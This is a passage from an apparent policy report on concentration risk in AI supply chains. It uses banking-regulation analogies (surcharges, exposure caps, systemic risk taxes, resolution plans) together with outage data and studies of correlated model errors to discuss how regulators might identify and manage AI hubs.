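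Public data from gateways are no substitute. Longpre and colleagues decided against using figures from OpenRouter, a well-known gateway, because its selection of models and its user base were limited and its figures were skewed towards models that customers couldn't reach through another service. Download counts can also understate long-term use, because a hospital that downloads a model once and runs it for three years adds only one download.

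### Dependencies found by failure

Data on banks have often improved only after a crisis. As Anand and colleagues note in their comparison of 25 markets, Mexico's central bank began to collect daily data on exposures between banks after the peso crisis of 1994, and in 2009 the G20 countries started a joint effort to close data gaps. An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 similarly exposed dependencies that its customers could not have known about.

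AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the disruption to two copies of a program that updates internet addresses, which were running at different speeds in AWS's Northern Virginia region. The slow copy replaced a new set of addresses with an old one, which the fast copy then deleted as out of date. This left DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use, without an address, so nothing could make a new connection to it.

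The fault began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, and engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 am. Over the following hours, other systems failed in turn:

1. The system that manages rented servers relied on DynamoDB and had lost contact with many machines. It became overloaded as it tried to reconnect them all, so customers still could not start new servers. Engineers had no established procedure for this problem.
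2. Once new servers could start, a backlog delayed their connection to the network.
3. The system that checks the equipment for distributing traffic mistook these delays for faults and removed working equipment from service.

AWS says the event ended at 2:20 pm, about 14 and a half hours after it began. Roughly four-fifths of that time came after customers could reach the database again.

During the AWS outage, users sent over 11 million problem reports about more than 2,500 companies to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, according to Salina Post (2025). Users reported problems with the broker Robinhood, the games Roblox and Fortnite, and Netflix, among others. McGraw Hill's *When Amazon's Computers Crashed, Much of the Internet Went With It* (2025) reports that the outage affected 142 AWS services. The Downdetector count is a rough guide to how far the outage spread, but one person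 can send several reports, and a report doesn't prove that the company depended on AWS. The count also misses companies whose staff called their own IT department instead.

For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not run queries with a certain type of login in any AWS region, because a defect made Redshift look up these logins in Virginia wherever the customer's data were. A firm that kept everything in Frankfurt would have had no reason to suspect that it depended on Virginia. A contract register would not have revealed this either, since the firm's entry would have listed only Amazon and perhaps the Frankfurt region.

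A map of companies is therefore too coarse for some purposes. It can show that many firms depend on Amazon, which may be enough to designate it, but not which internal service could bring them down together if it failed. Only Amazon could have drawn a more detailed map, and even Amazon may not have known about the Redshift defect. To find such links before they cause an accident, a provider has to deliberately switch off parts of its system and see what else stops.

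### How quickly the hubs change

A map of AI models also goes out of date quickly. The OECD counted 22 active language models in January 2024 and 453 in April 2026, while the number of developers rose from 9 to 47. At least 95 percent of the models active in April 2026 were therefore new since January 2024. These figures are net of retirements, so they don't show how many models developers withdrew.

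If AI requirements followed the G-SIB surcharge's two-year timetable, those based on data from January 2024 would have started around January 2026. By April 2026, at least 38 of the 47 developers would have been missing from those data. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because most new developers are not hubs, and the three developers that lead the business market were all active before 2024.

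Downloads are a better indication of what people use. Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads until late 2022, but their share then fell steeply. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads of models less than a year old, and American developers had 15.8 percent. Most of the rest were downloads of models from online communities and people with no known affiliation.

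The most downloaded model in that group was DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese developer released in January 2025. A score based on data from the end of 2024 would have left it out. Data from the end of 2025 would have included it, but on the G-SIB timetable any new requirement would not start until January 2028, three years after the model's release.

The leading publisher that year was lmstudio-community, with 16.4 percent of downloads. It mainly repackages other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. Longpre and colleagues point out that one can credit such downloads to either the repackager or the original developer. For a regulator, the hub is the repackager if the danger is an intruder tampering with the repackaged files, and the original developer if the danger is a flaw in the original model.

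These figures leave out models over a year old because outdated software keeps downloading them automatically, often without using them. Leaving them out is sensible for measuring popularity but could be a mistake for finding hubs, since a model like Mortar's may be important because thousands of products still contain it and nobody has replaced it.

Customers also may not switch models nearly as fast as new ones appear. A developer can lose its technical lead within months but keep most of its customers for years. Official figures on how long businesses take to switch would help, but the OECD finds even market shares difficult to obtain. It also warns that switching may become more expensive as companies build AI agents deeper into their systems and worry more about security. If so, switching models could become as hard as switching cloud providers.

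### The case for a slower list

The rapid turnover of models may matter less if the important hubs lie further down the supply chain. The three largest cloud companies, for example, kept almost the same combined share of a rapidly growing market over the past year, so they must also have won about three-fifths of the new spending. Chip suppliers are also hard to displace, because a rival would need years and a lot of money to catch up. The OECD reports that the five largest US technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025 and expected to invest $660 billion in 2026, which few newcomers could match.

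This is a good argument for keeping a list of cloud and chip hubs that changes slowly. A regulator using two-year-old data would probably still identify the largest cloud companies correctly, but the same data could be badly wrong about who depends on them. When a developer with hundreds of millions of users signs a large contract with a different cloud company, an outage at that company can do much more damage than it could a year earlier, even if its market share has barely changed.

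The regulator needs a faster process for models. Attaching duties to developers instead of individual models would help, because a developer usually outlasts its models. The regulator would still need to notice when a new developer, repackager or gateway becomes a hub, and an annual survey of the whole network would be too slow and expensive for that.

### Asking the users

A method from the study of epidemics finds hubs without a map of the network. In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (2003), Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham considered how to stop a disease or computer virus when there is too little vaccine for everyone and nobody knows who has the most contacts. They proposed choosing people at random, asking each to name one random contact, and vaccinating that contact. Someone with 50 contacts is ten times as likely to be named as someone with 5,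 so the vaccine tends to reach the best-connected people.

In networks with a few very well-connected members, vaccinating people at random stops an epidemic only once almost everyone is vaccinated. With the new method, vaccinating about 25 percent was enough in the networks that Cohen and colleagues studied, and vaccinating only people whom at least two others had named reduced the figure further. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) confirms that a full map of the network would still work better. The 25 percent figure applies to infections that pass from member to member. It is a poor guide to an outage that hits all of a provider's customers at once, but hubs tend to be named most often in either case.

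Suppose 1,000 hospitals each rely on one AI provider for scheduling. Provider A serves 400 of them, B serves 150, and 90 small providers serve 5 each. The regulator knows none of this and asks 50 randomly chosen hospitals to name their provider.

| Provider | Hospitals served | Expected mentions in 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 |
| B | 150 | 7.5 |
| Each of the 90 small providers | 5 | 0.25 |

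If the regulator investigates every provider with at least four mentions, it will almost certainly find A. It will miss B about 4 percent of the time, and the chance that it investigates any of the small providers is below 1 percent. If it instead investigated 50 of the 92 providers at random, it would still miss A nearly half the time.

The hospitals may not know which model is inside their software, so the regulator also has to question their suppliers. Suppose the 50 hospitals name 30 software makers, none of them more than three times, so no hub is visible yet. The regulator then asks those 30 makers which model their product needs, and finds that 35 of the 50 hospitals depend on Mortar. A third round of questions, to the model developers, would identify the cloud companies.

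This would need a legal duty to answer, which could be fairly light. Each organisation in the sample would name the suppliers whose failure would stop an important activity within a day, and estimate how long it could manage without them. Each supplier would then do the same for its own suppliers. Gateways would report the share of requests they send to each model, and firms that run open-weight models themselves would name the model and version. Most organisations would never receive the questions, and the regulator could keep the answers confidential.

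Providers would also find the results hard to manipulate. Cohen and colleagues expected fewer such problems than with a method that relies on people's estimates of their own contacts. An AI provider could not avoid designation by reducing its own figures every December, as banks do with their derivatives, because the information would come from its customers on dates it could not predict.

Small samples are better for finding hubs than for measuring their share. If 20 of 50 hospitals name provider A, its true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to a half, so the regulator could not detect a change of a few percentage points over three months. In a larger population, a sample of 1,000 would reduce the uncertainty to about 3 points either way. But a random sample of that size from the whole economy could still miss a program used by all 12 operators of a country's power grid,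 because it would probably include none of those operators. The regulator would need a separate sample for each vital sector, and in a sector that small it could survey every operator.

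## Limits and taxes on shared reliance

A surcharge or a designation places requirements on the hub. A regulator can also act on the links between a hub and the firms that depend on it, by capping each firm's reliance on the hub or charging for links that endanger others. Banks have faced such caps for decades, but the charges exist only in proposals and simulations.

### Limits on large exposures

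Under the Basel Committee's large-exposure standard, which took effect in 2019, a bank may not risk more than 25 percent of its Tier 1 capital (mainly shareholders' money) on any one borrower. The limit is 15 percent when one G-SIB lends to another. A bank with €40 billion of Tier 1 capital can therefore lend at most €10 billion to an ordinary borrower, and would still have three-quarters of its capital if the borrower repaid nothing.

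Banks must treat two borrowers as one if the failure of one would probably bring down the other. A similar rule for AI would count two software suppliers as one if both needed the same model.

The limit protects the lender more than the system. A hundred banks could each lend the maximum to the same company and lose a quarter of their capital on the same day. The limit also doesn't account for how one bank's failure spreads to others. A loan from a bank that owes nothing to other banks counts the same as a loan from a bank whose failure would cause ten more to fail.

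### A tax on the risk a loan adds

Poledna and Thurner (2014), in *Elimination of systemic risk in financial networks*, proposed a tax that would distinguish between those two loans. Their calculation uses DebtRank, a score for the share of the banking system's economic value that one bank's failure would affect. The calculation starts by assuming that the bank fails, so each of its lenders loses this fraction of its capital:

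W = min(loan / lender's capital, 1)

A lender that loses half its capital passes on half as much distress to its own lenders as it would if it failed, and so on along the chain. Each bank passes on distress only once, which keeps loops of debt from running for ever. The DebtRank Rᵢ of bank i adds up the distress of all the other banks, weighted by their share of the system's value. With pᵢ for the probability that bank i fails and V for the total value, the expected loss to the system is

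expected loss = V × Σᵢ pᵢ × Rᵢ

A regulator can calculate this with and without a proposed loan. The tax is

tax = ζ × (increase in expected loss)

where ζ is the share of the added risk that the regulator charges for. A loan that adds no risk is tax-free.

Suppose bank A wants to borrow 10 for a year and has a 2 percent chance of failing. Banks X and Y could each make the loan, and each has capital of 20 and an economic value of 20. X owes nothing to other banks. Y owes 10 to bank Z, which has capital of 20 and an economic value of 30. A has lent nothing to other banks. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the new loan changes none of these values.

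If A borrows from X and fails, X loses half its capital, which affects half its value, or 10. If A borrows from Y and fails, Y suffers the same loss but also passes on distress equal to a quarter of Z's capital, which affects another 7.5.

| Lender | Interest | Value affected if A fails | Tax (ζ = 1) | Interest plus tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.40 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.30 | 17.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

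Without the tax, A borrows from Y because Y is cheaper. The tax makes Y more expensive than X, so A chooses X, the lender that would spread less damage, even though the riskier loan is still allowed.

Poledna and Thurner found in data on Austrian banks that some loans added up to a thousand times more risk to the system than others of the same size. A tax based only on loan size would miss nearly all of this difference.

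They tested both taxes in the simulated economy that a later study used to test the capital surcharge, which barely helped. It had 20 banks, 100 firms and 1,300 households, and they averaged results over 10,000 runs. Without a tax, chains of failure could reach all 20 banks. The systemic risk tax kept the longest chains to less than half that length and eliminated the largest losses. The volume of lending between banks hardly changed, so the tax worked by redirecting loans rather than discouraging them. A flat tax of 0.2 percent on every loan between banks reduced losses only slightly, and lending fell drastically.

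In these results, banks paid only 2 percent of the calculated risk (ζ = 0.02). When they paid the full amount, the system became safer still, but lending fell sharply. A real regulator could not simply copy the 2 percent, because the model used each borrower's leverage in place of its actual probability of failure. The model also assumed that lenders to a failed bank recover nothing, which increases the losses the tax could prevent.

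A more serious limitation for AI is that the tax prices contagion but largely leaves out common exposure. Poledna and Thurner assumed that causes of joint bank failure other than contagion matter little, though they describe how to add joint failures if someone can estimate their probability.

Zlatić, Gabbi and Abraham (2014), in *Reduction of systemic risk by means of Pigouvian taxation*, doubted that such a tax could work in practice. Banks use these loans to cover cash shortages that may last only minutes. If one bank lends to another in the morning and borrows the same amount back in the afternoon, the loans cancel out, but the first loan may already have incurred the tax. Zlatić and colleagues also thought traders could not predict how the tax would affect their profits, and feared that the market would freeze.

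To make the tax practical, Poledna and Thurner suggest that a central bank could quote it before each loan and hold the quote for a limited time, as an airline booking system holds a fare. They considered the computing trivial even for several thousand banks. But the central bank would need real-time data on every loan and every bank's capital, and AI regulators are much further from having comparable data than central banks are.

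Zlatić and colleagues preferred a rescue fund to which every bank contributes in proportion to its size. The fund lets the first bank fail and gives its lenders the money they need to survive. In simulations based on an Italian money market with 112 to 177 participants, small contributions greatly reduced contagion. The fund avoids the need to price each loan, but money could not restore a lost AI service.

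### Rearranging the same links

A tax changes links one at a time. Diem, Pichler and Thurner (2019), in *What is the Minimal Systemic Risk in Financial Exposure Networks?*, calculated how much safer a banking system could become if someone rearranged all its loans at once. They took the loans between Austria's 70 largest banks in ten quarters from 2006 to 2008 and used an optimization program to redistribute them, leaving each bank's capital, total lending and total borrowing unchanged. On average, the banks' DebtRank fell by a factor of about 3.5.

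Part of this improvement may come from the way DebtRank treats very large loans. Suppose a bank with capital of 10 has lent 10 to each of four others, so the failure of any one of them would wipe it out. If it lends 40 to a single bank instead, only that bank's failure would wipe it out, and its contribution to the score improves. But that failure would leave the lending bank's own creditors with a loss of 30, and DebtRank does not count that loss because W cannot exceed 1. A large-exposure limit would forbid both arrangements.

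Diem and colleagues offer their result as a benchmark, not a plan for actual markets. Still, it shows that two systems with the same capital and the same amount of lending can differ greatly in risk.

In AI, too, a regulator that looked only at market share could miss a reduction in shared risk. Suppose two towns have two hospitals each. Both hospitals in one town use provider A for scheduling, and both in the other town use provider B. If one hospital in each town switches to the other provider, A and B still have two customers each, but an outage at one provider would no longer disrupt scheduling at both hospitals in the same town.

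### Caps and charges for AI

Large-exposure limits are set as a percentage of capital, which has no good counterpart for most AI failures. A cap for AI might instead limit the share of a firm's essential activities that would stop if a provider failed. The EU's DORA requires financial firms to assess concentration before they sign contracts for critical technology services, but it sets no cap. Leytes (2026) argues in *Cyber-Financial Contagion* that limits on reliance on AI vendors, similar in spirit to large-exposure limits, deserve serious study.

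A cap on reliance could apply to each customer or to a whole sector. Suppose 100 hospitals use two AI providers, A and B, for scheduling. If no hospital may rely on one provider for more than half its scheduling, all 100 split the work evenly, and each loses half its scheduling when A fails. If instead no provider may serve more than half the hospitals, 50 hospitals use only A and lose all their scheduling when it fails.

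The total loss is the same in both cases, but the cap on each hospital is better if a hospital can do its urgent work with half its scheduling, while the cap on the sector is better if hospitals can send patients to one another.

A badly designed cap on reliance on a single provider can increase risk. A hospital could comply by using provider A to read referrals and provider B to book operating rooms. Each patient needs both steps, so a failure at either provider would stop the process. If each provider fails independently 1 percent of the time, the process is down almost 2 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if one provider handled both steps. To avoid this, the rule would have to require that each provider be able to handle both steps.

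A sector cap also forces someone to decide which customers a popular provider must turn away, whereas a charge that rises with the provider's share of users leaves that choice to the customers. The economic case for such a charge is that customers do not consider how their choice of provider affects others. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring tool may appear best to each user but make society worse off, because its failures are correlated.

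Suppose provider A has 60 customers and provider B has 20, and each provider has a 0.5 percent chance of failing in a year. The harm to each customer equals the number of customers hit at once, because they all compete for the same scarce substitutes. A new customer could choose either provider.

| Provider | Expected harm to the new customer | Added expected harm to existing customers |
|---|---|---|
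| A | 0.005 × 61 = 0.305 | 0.005 × 60 = 0.30 |
| B | 0.005 × 21 = 0.105 | 0.005 × 20 = 0.10 |

If A's service is worth 0.25 more to the new customer than B's, the customer chooses A, because its own expected harm is only 0.20 higher there. But total expected harm is 0.40 higher, which outweighs the 0.25 benefit. A charge of 0.30 at A and 0.10 at B would lead the customer to choose B. The right charge in this example is proportional to the number of existing customers, and a regulator can set it without a complete map of the network.

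A flat charge on all AI use would be more like the flat tax on bank loans, because it would discourage use without moving anyone to a safer provider.

### Whether a second provider helps

A regulator could require firms to keep a second provider for activities that must not stop, instead of capping or taxing reliance. Suppose two providers are each down 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01 percent of the time, or less than an hour a year. If half of each provider's downtime comes from a cloud that both use, both are down about 0.5 percent of the time, or 44 hours a year. The second provider then cuts the time without service by only half, while a firm that assumed independence would expect a hundredfold reduction.

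| Share of each provider's failures with a common cause | Time both are down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 44 |
| 100% | 1.00% | 88 |

If a common cause accounts for only one in ten of each provider's failures, the two providers are down together about eleven times as often as they would be if their failures were independent. A duty to keep a second provider therefore protects much less if it doesn't also require the two to have different suppliers, and customers often can't see who those suppliers are.

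Shared services other than cloud computing can also cause several systems to fail at once. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a design for running AI models on many scattered computers, warns that copies in different places may still share a login service, a software update channel or a source of models. It recommends measuring how many requests the system completes during a disruption, as well as whether a backup stays online.

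Such a test could also show whether the backup has enough capacity. If A serves 60 percent of a market and B serves 40 percent, and all of A's customers switch to B during an outage, B's load rises to two and a half times normal. B may then fail too, even if the two providers share no suppliers.

Switching vendors may not help when a model is flawed. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, points out that two services may run on the same underlying model, so the backup can have the same flaw. Blier-Wong recommends that insurers keep a fallback that does not use the model at all, such as a loss calculation based only on the structured data in their records. This fallback cannot share the model's flaw, though it may be less accurate.

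### How often different models make the same mistake

Two models from different developers can also make the same mistake. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The formula also applies to outages. With rates of 1 percent and a correlation of 0.5, it gives the 0.5 percent from the two-provider example.

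Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 open-weight models from five families to judge the same true and false claims. They also trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, errors correlated at 0.36 between two models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly differed, at 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

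The formula helps explain why mixing model families achieved so little. If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Lowering the error rate to 15 percent while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces that share to 6.8 percent. A regulator worried about shared mistakes may therefore gain more from more accurate models than from a mix of families.

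A second model can also be used to check the first. On these numbers, with both models wrong 20 percent of the time and a correlation of 0.26 between their errors, the second would disagree with about 59 of every 100 errors the first makes, compared with 80 if their errors were independent. A second model kept only on standby would catch none of them, because nobody switches to a backup while the first model seems to be working.

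Measurements on pairs of models can understate how often a whole market fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas the correlations between pairs had predicted about 2 percent. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. Some of the problems may also have been too hard for the models of mid-2026. But it matters little to a regulator whether the models all fail because they are alike or because the task is hard, since customers would have nowhere to switch in either case.

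Other studies also found that models tend to make similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These studies used different tasks and measures, so the difference between 0.26 and 0.77 does not show a trend.

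A panel of many models can be worth surprisingly little. If k models have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula for the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models that graded the same material had a correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the same calculation, an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be worth less than 2.6.

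Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but they may have a larger share of those mistakes in common.

Measuring how much models differ is a better way to choose a second model than going by brand. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. If two models' answers take up less space when compressed together than separately, they share structure. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but the test needs only the models' outputs,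 so a regulator could run it without the developers' help.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) stresses that even varied models fail together when they rely on the same faulty evidence. Two hospitals using different models would both give a wrong dose if both models took the dose from the same incorrect database.

### Why more users do not average out a shared fault

An insurer with many customers can usually predict its total claims well because good and bad luck average out. Nagaraj and Lee prove that harm from faults in a shared model does not average out in this way. In their example, each AI agent's own faults cause an average harm of 0.15. There is also a 3 percent chance that a fault in the shared model adds a harm of 1 at every agent. The expected harm per agent is therefore 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18.

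They then look at the average harm per agent in the worst 5 percent of cases. With many agents, the separate faults settle at 0.15. The shared fault accounts for three-fifths of the worst cases, since 3 percent is three-fifths of 5 percent, so the average in those cases is

0.15 + (0.03 / 0.05) × 1 = 0.75

The number of agents does not appear in this formula. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave almost exactly the same result. Without the shared fault, the average in the worst cases would fall towards 0.15 as the number of agents grew.

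In the same example, if the agents were divided equally between two models with independent faults, the expected harm would still be 0.18, but the average harm in the worst 5 percent of cases would fall from 0.75 to 0.66. With ten such models, it would fall to about 0.32. Two models are therefore only slightly better than one, and the measured overlap between real models would make the improvement smaller.

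Diversity can also slow contagion between agents. Suppose each agent is linked to 10 others on average, and a compromise has a 15 percent chance of passing along each link. Each compromised agent would then compromise 1.5 others on average, and Nagaraj and Lee's formula implies that a large outbreak would affect about 58 percent of all agents. If more varied models cut the chance to 9 percent, that average would fall to 0.9 and outbreaks would stay small. Even at 15 percent, dividing the agents into ten isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to about 6 percent of all agents.

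These benefits weaken if agents respond to one another. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, every agent runs on a different AI model and has independent faults, but the agents still move together in bad times because they follow one another more closely under stress. Nobody has tested whether stress has this effect on real agents. In an experiment by Hansen and Lee, which Nagaraj and Lee cite, AI agents without special instructions followed the crowd less than human finance professionals did.

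Nagaraj and Lee also find that a widely used model is a more attractive target for attackers. The possible gain grows with the number of users, while the cost of finding a weakness may stay the same. Suppose an attack costs $1 million to prepare and would bring in $100 per user. It would be profitable against a provider with 16,000 users but not against either of two providers with 8,000 each, unless the same weakness worked on both. A larger provider can usually afford better security, but this offsets the added risk only if its defences improve faster than its value as a target.

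### A compromised AI vendor in a simulated banking system

Leytes combined contagion between technology suppliers with contagion between banks in a simulation of 60 AI vendors and 220 banks, with about 2,500 links between vendors and banks and 1,400 loans between banks. The median vendor served 32 banks and the largest served 194.

Each run started with one compromised vendor. On each simulated day, the compromise had a 10 percent chance of spreading to any other vendor that served one of the same banks, and each compromised vendor had an 18 percent chance of recovering. Compromised vendors impaired the banks they served. Badly impaired banks passed on losses to the banks they dealt with, some of which failed. The table shows the averages for vendors of high, medium and low importance.

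| Importance of first vendor | Vendors compromised at the peak | Banks impaired at the peak | Banks that failed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| Medium | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| Low | 6 | 12 | 0 | almost none |

The most important vendors scored about three times as high as the medium ones on Leytes's measure of importance but caused losses eight times as large. When two of the top five vendors were compromised at once, the number of impaired banks rose to 187 and the average loss to about $3 trillion. Compromising ten randomly chosen vendors of low importance impaired only about 27 banks in total and caused almost no losses. Leytes concludes that the danger comes from the concentration of vendors rather than their number.

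That conclusion fits the case for targeting hubs, but Leytes did not test a cap. That would have required spreading the same total reliance over more vendors and comparing the losses. The data are synthetic and not calibrated to any real country, so the dollar figures are not forecasts.

The simulation also makes the very strong assumption that a compromise can spread between vendors because they serve the same bank. Such vendors do not normally have access to each other's systems. In the simulation, the average vendor shared a bank with 41 others, and by Leytes's estimate each compromised vendor would infect about 23 more at the start. If real compromises rarely spread this way, the simulation greatly exaggerates the danger.

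If a compromise does spread between vendors through the customers they share, requiring customers to use more providers could backfire. The average bank in the simulation used 11 vendors, which makes 55 pairs of vendors with that bank in common. A twelfth vendor would add 11 pairs, each a possible route for the compromise.

### The costs of diversity

A cap or a charge may push customers towards weaker models. If 50 of 100 hospitals move from a model that errs in 5 percent of cases to one that errs in 8 percent, the average error rate rises to 6.5 percent. Patients benefit overall only if errors that hit every hospital at once do much more harm than scattered ones. They might, because a mistake is hard to notice when every hospital makes it and no hospital's results look unusual.

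Combining several models does not reliably avoid this drawback. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it. Chen likewise found that combinations rarely beat the best single model on tasks with checkable answers, unless there was a way to predict which model would be right on each question.

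Using more suppliers also increases the risk of a data breach. Suppose a hospital gives the same patient records to two providers, each with a 1 percent chance of a breach in a year. If the breaches are independent, adding the second provider raises the chance of a leak from 1 percent to almost 2 percent, though it makes a loss of service less likely. A duty to keep a backup therefore makes more sense for services that must not stop than for those whose main risk is a data breach. A hospital could reduce the extra risk by sending records to the backup only when it needs to switch.

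A hub can also repair a flaw for all its customers with one update. If ten providers each run their own copy of the same flawed component, ten teams have to install the fix, and customers of the slowest remain exposed the longest. In Leytes's simulation, when vendors took twice as long to install fixes, the average loss from a compromise of a top vendor rose by 45 percent, to $2,342 billion.

An update that fixes a flaw for every customer at once can also introduce a new one. A provider can limit that risk by sending the update to a small share of customers first, but the rest are then exposed to the old flaw for longer.

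## Planning for the failure or withdrawal of a hub

No surcharge, cap or backup rule can guarantee that a hub never fails. Bank regulators therefore require the largest banks to have a resolution plan, which sets out in advance how to close or transfer a failing bank while its vital services continue. The plan should let owners and some creditors lose their money without stopping payments or freezing deposits.

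### How regulators close a large bank

Ordinary bankruptcy is too slow for a bank. A court may need years to decide what each creditor gets, while depositors need their money right away. Regulators instead try to restore the bank's capital over a weekend by turning some of its debt into shares.

Suppose a bank has loans worth 100, funded by 82 from depositors and other protected creditors, 10 from holders of convertible bonds and 8 from its owners. If the loans lose 12, the owners' 8 does not cover the loss. The regulator cancels the old shares, writes off 4 of the bonds and turns the other 6 into new shares. The bank then has loans worth 88, owes 82 and has capital of 6. It can open on Monday without public money, owned by the former bondholders.

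G-SIBs must have capital and debt of this kind worth at least 18 percent of their risk-weighted assets, plus the surcharge. Regulators also penalise large banks for owning each other's convertible debt, because conversion would pass a failing bank's losses on to the others.

Even with new capital, a bank in resolution still needs its staff, software and access to payment systems. Regulators therefore make banks map these services in advance and write contracts that stop suppliers from leaving just because a regulator has stepped in.

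### The plan that Switzerland did not use

Credit Suisse, a Swiss G-SIB, had such a plan and more capital than the rules required when it failed in March 2023. Its clients had lost confidence after years of scandals and losses, and they withdrew about CHF 110 billion in the last three months of 2022 alone.

The Swiss authorities could have converted tens of billions of francs of Credit Suisse's bonds into shares. They feared that this would set off a wider crisis, so they arranged for UBS, the country's other G-SIB, to buy the bank for CHF 3 billion. The central bank offered up to CHF 200 billion in loans. The government guaranteed half of that amount and promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses. UBS gave up the guarantees within five months and taxpayers lost nothing, but they had carried a large risk.

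The supervisor wrote off about CHF 16 billion of one type of bond, whose terms allowed this when the state gave extraordinary support. Shareholders still received CHF 3 billion, although they normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the write-off unlawful, and the supervisor and UBS appealed.

The Financial Stability Board reviewed the case later in 2023 and concluded that the resolution plan had been a workable alternative, but it pointed to legal difficulties in converting bonds held by American investors and to the need for larger emergency loans. Since nobody tried the plan, the case is weaker evidence that such plans fail than that officials will avoid an untested plan when a buyer is available.

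The sale also left Switzerland with one very large bank instead of two, so the rescue made the remaining hub bigger.

### What must continue when an AI provider fails

Converting debt into shares could keep an insolvent AI developer in business, and ordinary bankruptcy courts can do something similar. But a court order or a sanction can also make an AI provider unavailable, and new capital would not fix that. A plan therefore has to start from the services that users need.

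| What must continue | What happens without it | Who could take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Applications stop within seconds | A cloud company that already hosts the model |
| Computing power | The model exists but cannot answer | The owner of the data centre, if someone pays |
| Security updates | Attackers exploit weaknesses that nobody repairs | A small team kept on from the developer |
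| Custody of the weights | Someone steals or loses the model | A secure host |

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers the model learned in training. Storing them costs little, since a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fits on a single one-terabyte disk. Running the model for many customers costs far more. If a server with eight chips can handle 50 requests at a time and customers send 50,000 at a time, the service needs 8,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $384,000 a day, or about $35 million for 90 days.

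In this case, money set aside in advance could keep an AI service running. A developer could reserve enough to cover its final 90 days of operation and keep that money out of reach of its other creditors, much as a bank must have debt that can be converted into equity if it fails. The reserve would have to grow with the developer's use, and it would not help if the chips themselves were unavailable.

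### Exit plans, notices and escrow

The EU's DORA puts the first duty to plan on the customer. A financial firm that buys a technology service for a critical or important function must have a documented and tested exit plan, with alternative suppliers and a way to move its data. Its contract must also oblige the supplier to keep serving it during a suitable transition period.

Under the EU's Data Act, cloud customers in every sector can switch providers with no more than two months' notice. The provider must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if the 30-day deadline is technically impossible to meet. From January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. These rules make it easier to leave a provider that is still operating, but a bankrupt provider may be unable to comply.

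When the British IT company 2e2 became insolvent in 2013, nobody had set money aside to keep its data centres running, so customers had to pay. The administrators asked them for nearly £1 million and warned that returning everyone's data could take up to 16 weeks.

AI developers make some promises of their own. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In November 2025 it also committed to preserve the weights of all such models for at least as long as the company exists. That commitment guards against the permanent loss of a model, but it does not oblige Anthropic to keep running old models for customers. It also lapses if the company ceases to exist, which is the kind of event a resolution plan is meant to cover. Notice periods can depend on the product. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed an older model, GPT-4o,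 from ChatGPT, and brought it back for paying users after complaints.

Escrow could fill part of the gap. Under a software escrow agreement, an independent agent holds a program's source code and releases it to the customer if the supplier fails. For AI, the agent would also need to hold the software that runs the model, the safety filters around it and instructions for operating both. Most hospitals could not use this package because they lack the chips and staff to run the model.

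Giving thousands of customers a copy of a frontier model would also be dangerous. Someone would probably steal it from one of them, and nobody could recall the stolen copy. A better recipient would be a single operator that is already secure enough, such as a cloud company that hosts the model under contract. That company already has a copy, so the arrangement would not create another target for thieves. It would not work, though, if the cloud company failed at the same time as the developer.

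### Winding up a developer

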